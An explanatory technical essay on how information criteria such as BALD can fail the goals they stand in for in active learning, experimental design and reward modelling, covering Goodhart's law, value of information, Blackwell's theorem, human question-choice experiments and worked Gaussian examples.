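# When a learner's information criterion fails its goal: proxy objectives in active learning, experimental design and reward modelling

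## How a learner chooses its data, and what Goodhart's law says about the choice

Active learning is machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. It is useful when unlabelled data are plentiful but labelling requires money or an expert's time. Statisticians have long studied the same problem as experimental design, where they choose which measurement to make next. Reward modelling raises it too. Developers fit a model to human or machine judgements of behaviour, use that model to train an AI system, and have to decide which judgements to pay for. In all these fields, the learner usually scores the data it could collect and selects the data with the highest score. The scoring rule is called the criterion, or the acquisition function in some machine-learning papers. It stands in for a goal, such as accurate predictions or a good decision. Data that score highly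 don't always serve that goal well, and when they don't, selecting by score may work less well than choosing at random.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, built a small case of this. A classifier has to sort points on a plane into two classes. The pool, meaning the set of unlabelled candidates, holds 100,000 points, and the budget covers 50 labels. The classifier starts from four labelled points, two from each class, and then goes round a loop:

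1. Score every candidate in the pool with the criterion, using the model as it stands.
2. Query the candidate with the highest score, so that the labelling source supplies its label.
3. Add the new pair to the training set and refit the model.
4. Go back to the first step, until the budget runs out.

When refitting the model is slow, as with deep networks, practitioners usually select the several highest-scoring candidates in each round, as *BatchBALD* (2019) describes. Random selection draws from the pool without scoring, which makes it the natural baseline. BALD, a popular information criterion, did far worse than random selection over 100 repetitions.

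A learner could instead score each candidate by how much its label would improve test performance. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), who named BALD in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this for practical reasons. It requires a lot of computation, the learner may not know the loss function or the test inputs in advance, and the same data may have to serve several uses. An information criterion avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how the data will be used, but for the same reason it can choose data poorly suited to that use. In their experiments, however, BALD compared well with methods that knew the loss.

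### Entropy, information gain and BALD

Entropy measures how uncertain an unknown quantity is. For a quantity $z$ with probabilities $p(z)$ it is

$$H[p(z)] = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

An observation is informative about some unknown $\psi$ to the extent that it lowers the entropy of $\psi$. Since the learner has to choose before it sees the label, it averages over the labels that its own model predicts. The expected information gain (EIG) from labelling a candidate $x$ is

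$$\mathrm{EIG}_\psi(x) = H[p(\psi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\big[H[p(\psi\mid x,y)]\big],$$

where $y$ is the label. The same number is the mutual information between $\psi$ and $y$: the amount by which learning either one lowers the entropy of the other, on average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The formula leaves open what $\psi$ should be, and most of the trouble comes in through that choice.

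BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, sets $\psi$ to the model's parameters $\theta$. Given the data $\mathcal{D}$ so far, the score has two forms:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[\theta\mid\mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta\mid x,y,\mathcal{D}]\big] = H[y\mid x,\mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big].$$

The first is the entropy that the parameters lose. The second is the entropy of the model's overall prediction, minus the average entropy of the prediction once the parameters are fixed. They are equal because the joint entropy of $\theta$ and $y$ can be written either as the entropy of $\theta$ plus what remains in $y$ once $\theta$ is known, or as the entropy of $y$ plus what remains in $\theta$ once $y$ is known. Equating the two sums and rearranging turns one form into the other.

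For example, suppose only two parameter settings remain, each with probability one half, and every label is "cat" or "dog".

| Candidate | P(cat), setting 1 | P(cat), setting 2 | Entropy of overall prediction | Average entropy with setting fixed | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

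A scores highest because the two settings make confident and opposite predictions, so its label will be strong evidence for one over the other. B is just as uncertain when the two settings' predictions are averaged, but both settings give each label a 50% chance, so seeing the label gives no evidence about which setting is right.

We can check the first form with candidate C. Before the label arrives, the entropy over the settings is 1 bit. The label "cat" has probability 0.7 and would raise the probability of setting 1 to 0.643, leaving 0.940 bits. The label "dog" has probability 0.3 and would lower it to 0.167, leaving 0.650 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.853 bits, so the expected gain is again 0.147 bits.

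The second form made the method practical because it requires only the current model and entropies over labels. With 100,000 candidates and two possible labels, the first form requires 200,000 hypothetical model updates in every round, as well as entropies over a parameter space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

*Galaxy Zoo* (2019) uses BALD to choose which galaxy images to label. It defines an informative galaxy as one that is "informative for the model", though the project's purpose was to predict the shapes of galaxies better. Criteria of this family are still in use. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) presents BALD alongside expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which sets $\psi$ to the model's predictions on inputs from the target distribution, the inputs the model will receive in use. *When, Where, How* (2026) computes a version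 of EPIG with a frozen foundation model for tabular data.

### The goal, the criterion and the number on the screen

In the opening case, the goal is accuracy on new points, and the criterion is the expected information gain about the parameters. The criterion has an exact value once the model and data are fixed, but the computer ranks points by an estimate of it, because nobody can compute the exact posterior (the updated beliefs about the parameters) for that classifier. Bickford Smith and colleagues approximated the posterior and drew 5,000 samples from the approximation to estimate the scores. For a pool of 100,000 points, that means roughly half a billion predictions per round.

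More computation or a better approximation can bring the estimate closer to the criterion. Sometimes the estimate is already very close. For example, one of the two approximations in the formula that Houlsby and colleagues derived for this kind of classifier changes the integral concerned by at most 0.27%. A more accurate estimate does not reduce mismatch, the difference between how the criterion ranks the candidates and how much each would benefit the goal. If the criterion is bad, a noisy estimate may do less harm than a precise one, because noise makes the selection more random.

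The same score can also estimate one quantity reasonably well and another poorly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the BALD score is better understood as an approximate measure of how far parameter uncertainty will fall in the short run than as the part of a model's predictive uncertainty that more data would remove. Researchers often read it the second way, but the paper argues that it can be a highly inaccurate estimate of that part. The paper starts from the final decision and its loss function, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action under current beliefs. With squared error, this uncertainty is variance. It is entropy only when the task is to report probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, so entropy suits only some goals, even though it looks like a neutral choice.

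*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar distinction for machine learning in general. It separates the gap between what a developer intends and the objective the developer writes down from the gap between that objective and what training achieves. The second gap arises because the model family may be too small, the data are finite, and the search for the best parameters stops short. The paper argues for a principled limit on how hard anyone should optimise general-purpose AI, but that conclusion needs many further premises. The distinction is useful even without it, because a developer who has closed the second gap may not have narrowed the first at all.

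### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual name for what happens when people optimise a stand-in for their goal. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) traces the law to the early 1970s, when several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting measures that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

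*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its set-up, each state of a system has a value $G$ under the goal and a value $M$ under the proxy, and a regulator keeps only the states where $M$ exceeds some threshold. In data selection, the states are the candidates and the proxy is the criterion.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and the hardest to escape. If $M$ equals $G$ plus noise, selecting for a high $M$ selects partly for a high $G$ and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's $G$ is on average lower than its $M$. Data selection fits this description well, since a mediocre candidate can top the pool when sampling error inflates its estimated score. The effect is fairly harmless because, in the simple model, candidates with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the difference in their scores.

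In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a simplified model, such as a low-degree polynomial that fits the ordinary range but fails outside it. Another is a real change in the system's behaviour, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Extremal Goodhart can also occur when a learner chooses its data. Information about the parameters and usefulness for prediction may rise together among ordinary inputs, while the highest information scores belong to outliers that the classifier will rarely encounter. This is more worrying than the regressional effect because the change can be sharp and, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, harder to anticipate.

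Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as a teacher altering grades, which raises the metric without improving learning. It fits a learner's choice of data poorly, because scoring a fixed pool and querying a point from it doesn't change the points. The closest case may be a learner that queries so many borderline points that its human labellers tire and give noisier labels than the model assumes.

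Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims, as in the possibly apocryphal story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A fixed pool contains no such agent, so again the fit is weak. The fit is better if strangers can add to the pool, because a contributor paid for every image the learner selects has a reason to upload strange ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. He was writing about monetary policy, which people in the economy could respond to. His case is arguably closest to the causal and adversarial variants, which apply least well to data selection. Calling a failed information criterion an instance of Goodhart's law therefore uses the name slightly loosely.

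### Wrong from the start, or wrong only at the top

Goodhart's law fits even more loosely when a criterion is wrong before anyone optimises it, because no relationship collapses. One example is the rule that queries the candidate with the highest predictive entropy, which is BALD without its second term. In regression with the same noise everywhere, the missing term is constant, so the two rules rank candidates identically. In classification they differ, and the simpler rule gives candidates A and B in the table above the same score. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which such a rule repeatedly queries points near the class boundary or in noisy regions, a fault that searching a smaller pool would not fix.

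A little algebra shows how different this is from a criterion that fails under pressure. Write $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the discrepancy, and suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$. The expected value of the goal at a given score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

a straight line through the origin. With $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0$ the slope is two thirds, and a higher score always means a better candidate on average. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ the slope is minus one quarter, and selection hurts from the first step. In neither case does the line turn round. For a criterion to help at first and harm later, something has to depart from the Gaussian picture.

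Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, classify what happens to the goal among candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. With no Goodhart effect, proxy and goal stay correlated and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation falls to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the expected goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The paper proves that the Gaussian model is benign whenever the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Finding no correlation between score and usefulness among the top hundred candidates therefore does not show that the criterion failed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the outcome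 depends heavily on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values.

The best count of how often optimising a proxy first helps and then harms comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is trained to earn reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small artificial environments, drew a true reward function and a second one at random, and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the truth. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder while tracking the true reward, which rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure comes from one grid of toy problems and is a poor guide to the rate in practice, but it is evidence against treating the fall as inevitable.

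Those experiments increased the optimization pressure by weakening a penalty that kept the policy close to random. For a learner with a pool, the pressure instead depends on how many candidates it searches and how many rounds it runs. If the errors in the scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 2.5 among 100 candidates and about 4.4 among 100,000, so a pool a thousand times larger less than doubles it. Extreme values grow faster with pool size when the distribution has heavier tails. The points in the opening case come from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so the farthest of 100,000 lies roughly four times as far out as the farthest of 100. BALD's accuracy fell as that pool grew.

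Repeated rounds of selection strengthen this effect. Fifty rounds over that pool of 100,000 points produce about five million scores, and the point selected in each round is added to the training data for the model used to score the next. A criterion that favours outlying points therefore affects the model as well as the data. Random selection doesn't have this problem, because a single draw from 100,000 points has the same distribution as a single draw from 100.

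## When more information means a better decision, and when it does not

To judge a criterion, we need to compare it with a score for the goal itself. Decision theory provides one, called the value of information. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment $a$ without knowing the patient's illness $z$, and each combination has a loss $\ell(z,a)$. Given her beliefs $p(z)$, the best treatment is the one with the lowest expected loss. A test may change those beliefs, and with them the best treatment. The value of information is the expected loss of the best treatment before the test, minus the expected loss of the best treatment after it, averaged over the possible results.

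This value is never negative by the doctor's own beliefs, because she can always ignore the result and give the treatment she had already chosen. If the test takes time or money, she subtracts that afterwards.

A single test result can leave a decision-maker less sure than before. Say she is 90% confident of a diagnosis and a test lowers this to 60%. Her chance of error has risen from 10% to 40%, so the test seems to have done harm. DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that such a result is as informative as any other, since it tells her that her earlier confidence may have been misplaced. He proposes using the new beliefs to compare the expected utility of the action that is now best with that of the action she would have taken without the test. The difference is never negative, and its average over the possible results equals the value of information. It is zero whenever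 the old action is still best, however far the beliefs have moved.

### Every loss has its own entropy

Statisticians call the lowest expected loss available under current beliefs the generalised entropy:

$$h_\ell[p(z)] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(z,a)].$$

The value of observing the label or result $y$ of a query $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = h_\ell[p(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}\big[h_\ell[p(z\mid x,y)]\big].$$

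This is the formula for expected information gain with $h_\ell$ in place of Shannon's $H$. The average on the right is essentially what statisticians call the Bayes risk (*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, 2020).

The idea goes back to DeGroot's *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962). DeGroot let any suitable function of the beliefs measure uncertainty, and defined the information in an experiment as the expected decrease in that function. He wrote that the choice of function would typically depend on how the experimenter will use the knowledge, and that the loss function would presumably determine it when the actions and losses are specified.

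Under squared error, the best guess is the mean, so the generalised entropy is the variance. If the learner must name the state, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best answer is the most probable state, so the generalised entropy is one minus that state's probability.

These measures and Shannon entropy can rank the uncertainty of two sets of beliefs in opposite orders. A forecaster who thinks tomorrow's temperature will be either 10 or 30 degrees, with equal probability, has 1 bit of entropy and a variance of 100. If she instead gives equal probability to 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, she has 2 bits and a variance of only 1.25. The same can happen in medical diagnosis. With two candidate illnesses at 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit and the best guess is wrong half the time. With three candidates at 60%, 20% and 20%, the entropy rises to 1.37 bits but the best guess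 is wrong only 40% of the time.

Some definitions, such as the one in *On the Structure of Information* (2024), also subtract the loss that would remain under perfect knowledge. This does not change which observation is chosen, because the subtracted amount is the same on average before and after the observation.

DeGroot also gives the converse, that every sufficiently regular measure of uncertainty is the generalised entropy of some decision problem. Someone who picks a measure without considering any decision has therefore still picked a decision problem, perhaps without knowing which one.

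### The decision problem behind Shannon entropy

A short derivation shows why Shannon entropy goes with reporting probabilities under logarithmic loss. The action is a distribution $q$ over the possible states, and the loss is $-\log q(z)$, so a report that gave the true state a high probability loses little. If the beliefs are $p$, the expected loss of reporting $q$ is

$$-\sum_z p(z)\log q(z) = H[p] + \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

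The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q=p$. The best report is therefore the honest one, $q=p$, and its expected loss is $H[p]$. So under log loss, the generalised entropy is Shannon entropy, and the value of information is exactly the expected information gain about $z$. In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) derive the same equivalence as a special case of a framework that they also use to build practical algorithms for other losses.

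Dennis Lindley brought Shannon's measure into experimental design in 1956 with *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He wrote in the abstract that the measure is for cases where the object "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His student José Bernardo showed in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, with a suitable choice of actions and a constraint on the utility function.

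A recent essay that shares its title with Bernardo's paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, sets out the argument. A scientist has to report a distribution for an unknown $\theta$, and her utility depends on the report and the truth. Bernardo places three conditions on it:

- Honesty is the best policy: reporting her actual beliefs, and nothing else, maximises her expected utility.
- The utility is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability density she gave to the true value.
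- It varies smoothly with the report.

The only utilities that satisfy all of these conditions have the form $A\log q(\theta)+B(\theta)$. The term $B$ cancels because it has the same average before and after the experiment. The expected gain in utility is therefore $A$ times the expected information gain, so ranking experiments by either quantity gives the same order.

This is a good argument for information gain when a scientist can't say how the results will be used, which is the situation Bernardo had in mind. But it depends on the locality condition, which is harder to justify than honesty, according to the essay. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees and two forecasters gave that value the same probability. A local utility scores them equally, even if one put the rest of her probability on 21 degrees and the other put it on 40. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of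 the reported probabilities, also rewards honesty but is not local. Its generalised entropy is $1-\sum_z p(z)^2$, so a forecaster scored that way may want different data.

DeGroot proves that the value of information is additive for every utility function. The expected value of the information from two observations equals the expected value from one, plus what the other is then expected to add. Additivity therefore does not single out Shannon's measure either, contrary to a claim in the literature for which DeGroot cites Lindley.

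### Informative tests that change nothing

Suppose a patient's condition consists of a letter, A or B, and a number from 1 to 4, with all eight combinations equally likely. Each letter has its own treatment, which always works for that letter and never for the other. The number doesn't affect treatment. A test that reveals the number removes 2 of the condition's 3 bits of entropy, but the doctor still has to guess the letter, so her chance of success stays at 0.5. A test that reveals the letter removes only 1 bit but raises that chance to 1. A doctor who maximises expected information gain about the condition will order the number test, even though the letter test leads to better treatment.

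She can easily fix this case by setting the unknown $\psi$ to the letter alone. The number test then yields 0 bits and the letter test yields 1, so the criterion ranks them correctly.

Choosing the right unknown to learn about doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose someone has to guess whether a hypothesis with probability 0.8 is true. Test X gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Test Z comes out positive 20% of the time when the hypothesis is false, and never when it is true.

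| Result | Probability of result | Probability of hypothesis afterwards | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| X indicates true | 0.65 | 0.923 | true |
| X indicates false | 0.35 | 0.571 | true |
| Z positive | 0.04 | 0 | false |
| Z negative | 0.96 | 0.833 | true |

Test X gives 0.123 bits about the hypothesis. It shifts the probability of the hypothesis a lot, but never to below one half, so the best guess is "true" whatever the result and accuracy stays at 0.8. Test Z gives 0.098 bits. It usually shifts the probability very little, but in the 4% of cases where it comes out positive, it corrects a wrong guess, which raises accuracy to 0.84. X therefore ranks above Z on information gain but below it on accuracy, even though all the information is about the hypothesis the person has to guess.

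The ranking also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the hypothesis is that a patient is healthy, and that treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 1 while sending a sick one home incurs a loss of 3. Without a test, the doctor should send the patient home, with an expected loss of 0.6 against 0.8 for treatment. With test X, she treats whenever the result indicates illness, which reduces the expected loss to 0.35. With test Z, she treats only after a positive result, which reduces it to 0.48. X is now worth 0.25 and Z only 0.12. X becomes more valuable than Z once the loss from sending a sick patient home exceeds about 1.8 times the loss from treating a healthy one.

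The information that identifies the true state most accurately does not always lead to the best decision. Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, call the intuition that one should search for accuracy and consider payoffs only when acting "distinctly wrong". The two tests support their view. Z is more accurate whatever the costs, but at a cost ratio of 3 the doctor who orders it gives up about half of the available benefit.

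### Blackwell's theorem

For some pairs of experiments, every decision-maker would agree that one is at least as valuable as the other. David Blackwell worked out which pairs in the early 1950s, and *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back to him. Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone who doesn't know the true state could imitate B's results using only A's result and a random device. Blackwell's theorem is that A is at least as valuable as B for every loss function and every prior belief if and only if B is a garbling of A.

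The first half of the proof is that someone with the better experiment can run the random device on its result and then act as the holder of the garbled version would, so they can't do worse. For the other half, the experiments that someone could imitate from a given one form a convex set. If an experiment lies outside that set, a hyperplane separates it from the set, and the hyperplane's coefficients serve as payoffs under which the outside experiment does better than the given one.

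In the earlier table of labels, where two parameter settings remained, candidate C is a garbling of candidate A. Changing A's label from "cat" to "dog" 5% of the time and from "dog" to "cat" 45% of the time gives exactly C's probabilities under both settings. A is therefore at least as good as C for any decision that depends on which setting is right, so BALD's ranking of the two is safe for all such decisions.

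Tests X and Z have no such relationship. Both of X's results can occur when the hypothesis is true, so no random device can turn them into a result that occurs only when it is false, as Z's positive result does. A random device can't turn Z's results into X's either. To say "true" 75% of the time when the hypothesis is true, as X does, it would have to say "true" after 75% of negative Z results. It would then say "true" at least 60% of the time when the hypothesis is false, whereas X does so only 25% of the time. Blackwell's theorem therefore implies that some decision-makers are better off with X and others with Z, as we saw with the two sets of costs.

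Even under Shannon entropy, the order of X and Z depends on the prior. If the prior probability of the hypothesis is 0.99 instead of 0.8, X yields 0.008 bits and Z yields 0.014. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, studied orderings that fix one measure of uncertainty and rank one experiment above another only if it does at least as well under every prior. Such an ordering is partial, so it leaves some pairs of experiments unranked.

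Information gain never ranks an experiment below a garbled version of it, but it can exaggerate the difference between them. In one of DeGroot's examples, an observation is uniform between 0 and 3 in one state and uniform between 1 and 4 in the other. A reading below 1 or above 3 identifies the state, and any other reading reveals nothing about it. The garbled version records only whether the reading was above 2. If the states are equally likely, the full reading gives 0.333 bits and the garbled version 0.082, about a quarter as much. Someone who must always name a state is right two thirds of the time with either one. The discarded information would matter to someone who had to decide when to be confident.

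### A ceiling without a floor

Information gain does put an upper limit on value. Suppose the best and worst possible payoffs differ by $R$. Take any result $y$, which moves the beliefs from $p$ to $p_y$, and let $a_y$ be the best action under $p_y$. The best action under $p$ has an expected payoff at least as high as $a_y$ has under $p$. So when the beliefs move from $p$ to $p_y$, the best expected payoff rises by no more than the expected payoff of $a_y$ does.

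That change is at most $R$ times the total variation distance between $p$ and $p_y$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). Finally, we average over the results. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence is the expected information gain. Together these steps give

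$$\mathrm{VoI} \le R\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{TV}(p_y,p)\big] \le R\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_y\,\|\,p)}\Big] \le R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{EIG}}.$$

With a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the ceilings for the four tests are as follows.

| Test | Information (bits) | Ceiling on value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.000 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Letter | 1.000 | 0.589 | 0.5 |
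| X | 0.123 | 0.206 | 0 |
| Z | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.04 |

The inequality puts a ceiling on a test's value, so a test with very little information can't be worth much. It sets no minimum, however, and even a test with a great deal of information may be worth nothing. A learner can therefore use information gain more safely to discard candidates than to choose among the rest, though even for discarding it needs a low threshold. If two states are equally likely and a test is right 55% of the time, the test gives only 0.007 bits but raises accuracy by 0.05, almost exactly the ceiling. Test X gives seventeen times as much information and is worth nothing to the person who has it. The ceiling stops being useful at 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, beyond which it exceeds the whole range of payoffs.

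*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) derives an information-theoretic bound on the value of perfect information that holds without a fixed payoff range if extreme payoffs are rare enough. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) describes upper and lower frontiers of expected utility as a function of the amount of information. The upper frontier is concave, so even in the best case each further bit adds no more expected utility than the one before.

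### How people choose their questions

Psychologists have used information gain as a model of human curiosity, and have asked whether people seek information for its own sake or to help them decide. Most experiments could not settle this, because the same question is usually best under each of the candidate theories. *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) used a computer to search for situations in which the theories disagree as strongly as possible.

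Their 129 students classified pictures of plankton into two species, one of which made up 70% of the specimens. The plankton had two features, such as an eye and a claw, each with two forms. The students first saw both features and learned from feedback, typically over 700 to 1,100 trials depending on the condition. The 113 who mastered the probabilities went on to 101 trials in which they could look at only one feature before answering.

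Two of the four conditions have the same structure as tests X and Z. In one of them, a form of feature F appeared in 24% of the rarer species and never in the common one, while a form of feature G appeared in 57% of the common species and never in the rarer one. G gives 0.280 bits about the species and F gives 0.135. But the common species remains the better guess whichever form of G appears, so looking at G does not improve accuracy, while looking at F raises it by 0.072. In both conditions, 82% of the students mostly looked at F, and the median student looked at F on 97% of trials. Most students thus usually chose the feature with the higher value of information when all correct answers count equally, a measure psychologists call probability gain.

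In a follow-up experiment, the two features were equally useful for accuracy, but one was more informative and was the only one that could give a certain answer. Only 12 of 22 students preferred it. If people valued information for its own sake, even slightly, we would expect more of them to choose that feature, since doing so did not reduce accuracy.

When the researchers instead described the probabilities in words and numbers, only 27% and 30% of people in the two conditions above chose the feature that improved accuracy, and most chose the more informative one. A student's choices after learning from experience also did not predict the same student's choices in the written version. Nelson and colleagues warn that results from written problems may not carry over to tasks where people learn the probabilities from experience.

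The experienced students may not have been working out the value of each feature. Meder and Nelson trained people in a similar task and then varied the rewards. People who had learned from feedback about the true species kept looking at the feature that was best for accuracy, even when a different one would have earned more money. Others learned under unequal rewards and looked at the right feature while those rewards lasted. When the rewards changed to favour accuracy, they mostly kept looking at a feature that was now worse for both accuracy and money. This looks more like a habit of attending to whatever was useful in training than a fresh calculation, and the same habit could explain much of the 2010 result.

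*Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2012) came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a game similar to Battleship. Players uncovered squares of a grid to find hidden shapes, losing one point per square. They could stop at any time and paint in the squares they thought belonged to a shape, losing two points per error. The researchers compared each choice with two models, one that chose the square with the highest expected information gain about the board and one that chose the square expected to save the most points.

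The models diverge because hypotheses can differ in size. Suppose the hidden shape is one of three equally likely rectangles, and the player tests a square that belongs to only one of them. A hit identifies the shape and a miss rules out one rectangle, so the test gives 0.918 bits whichever rectangle she chooses. In the researchers' illustration, a miss on the largest rectangle leaves four squares in doubt, compared with eight after a miss on the smallest, so testing the largest saves more points.

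An earlier version with six players used rectangles of various sizes, but the two models' predictions were too similar for the data to separate them. Large shapes overlapped many smaller ones, so testing a large shape also ruled out many hypotheses. The new version used letter shapes, for which the models' predictions differed more. Sixteen students played 30 games each. They chose one of the five best available squares by information gain on about 57% of trials, and one of the five best by expected savings on 35%. Information gain gave the better statistical fit for all sixteen students.

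The result is consistent, but it doesn't show that people ignore payoffs. Players uncovered more squares than necessary in only 4% of games, so they did respond to the cost of looking. As Markant and Gureckis acknowledge, both models evaluated only the next square to uncover, whereas the players knew they could uncover several before painting. A person who plans several moves might reasonably narrow down the hypotheses first. The savings model also assumes that a player paints each square at random in proportion to her beliefs. A player who painted the most probable colour would make fewer errors, and might value the squares differently. The study therefore compares information gain with one particular account of usefulness, not with the value of information as decision theory defines it.

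The two experiments also differed in their tasks. The plankton students practised one fixed problem with feedback for hundreds of rounds, and then got a single look before each answer. In the shape game, the usefulness of each square changed from move to move, depending on which boards were still possible. Markant and Gureckis suggest that information gain may serve as a general-purpose strategy, since a person can use it even when the consequences of remaining uncertain are hard to predict.

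Their later work casts doubt on even that. In *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, they report that people choose queries by how unpredictable the outcome is. Someone who chooses this way might keep flipping a coin she already believes to be fair. This strategy is less efficient than choosing by information gain when some queries are more reliable than others. In the shape game, each possible board fixes the contents of every square, so the most unpredictable square is always the most informative, and the 2012 experiment could not have told the two strategies apart.

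## Information about parameters that predictions do not need

The number test gave the doctor 2 bits of information about her patient, but none about which treatment to choose. A learner that uses BALD can waste labels in the same way, because BALD counts information about all of a model's parameters, whether or not they affect the predictions we need.

Suppose a model has two independent Gaussian unknowns, with variances 1 and 9. The learner can measure either one, with noise of variance 1, but only has to predict the first. Measuring an unknown of variance $v$ with this noise gives $\tfrac12\ln(1+v)$ nats of information about it.

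| Query | BALD (nats) | Information about the target (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant unknown, variance 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Irrelevant unknown, variance 9 | 1.151 | 0 |

BALD ranks the useless query first. The damage is limited in this case, because one measurement reduces the variance of the irrelevant unknown to 0.9, and measuring it again would score only 0.321. The learner therefore measures the relevant unknown next, and then alternates between the two. It wastes half its labels, about as many as it would by choosing queries at random.

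With more irrelevant unknowns, BALD does worse than random selection. If there are 100 of them, each with variance 9, BALD measures all 100 before the relevant one. A learner that picked one of the 101 unknowns at random each time would have a 63% chance of measuring the relevant one within 100 measurements.

Whether this happens depends on the model. In a straight-line fit, every prediction depends on the same slope and intercept, so learning about them usually improves predictions everywhere. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that this link is much weaker in flexible models. Deep neural networks can have many redundant parameters, so a label may help distinguish parameter settings that make the same predictions on every input of interest. Other models have, in effect, infinitely many parameters, most of which may concern inputs the model will never receive.

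### Unlimited information, none of it useful

Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The unknown parameter is the whole function. Its value has variance 1 at every input, and its values at $x$ and $x'$ have correlation $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, which is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at 2 and 0.0001 at 3. Each label is the function's value plus noise of variance 1.

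The learner needs predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, but it collects $M$ labels at the inputs $M, 2M, \ldots, M^2$. Since everything is Gaussian, the information these labels give about the function is

$$\mathrm{BALD} = \tfrac12 \ln\det\Omega_M,$$

where $\Omega_M$ is the covariance matrix of the labels. Its diagonal entries are all 2, the function's variance plus the noise. Its other entries are at most $e^{-M^2}$, which shrinks so fast that the determinant approaches $2^M$. BALD therefore approaches $\tfrac{M}{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.347 nats per label, and grows without limit.

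As $M$ grows, the labels move away from the interval where the learner needs predictions. The nearest label is at least $M-1$ from the interval, so its covariance with the function's value at any point there is at most $e^{-(M-1)^2}$. Two jointly Gaussian quantities with correlation $\rho$ have mutual information $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats, so the information about each prediction goes to zero. The table gives the information about the function's value at 1, the point in the interval where the labels are most informative.

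| $M$ | Inputs labelled | Information about the function (nats) | Information about its value at 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0.693 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 1.040 | 0.00008 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 1.386 | 0.000000004 |

A single label at 0.5 would give only 0.347 nats about the function, but at least 0.18 nats about its value at every point of the interval.

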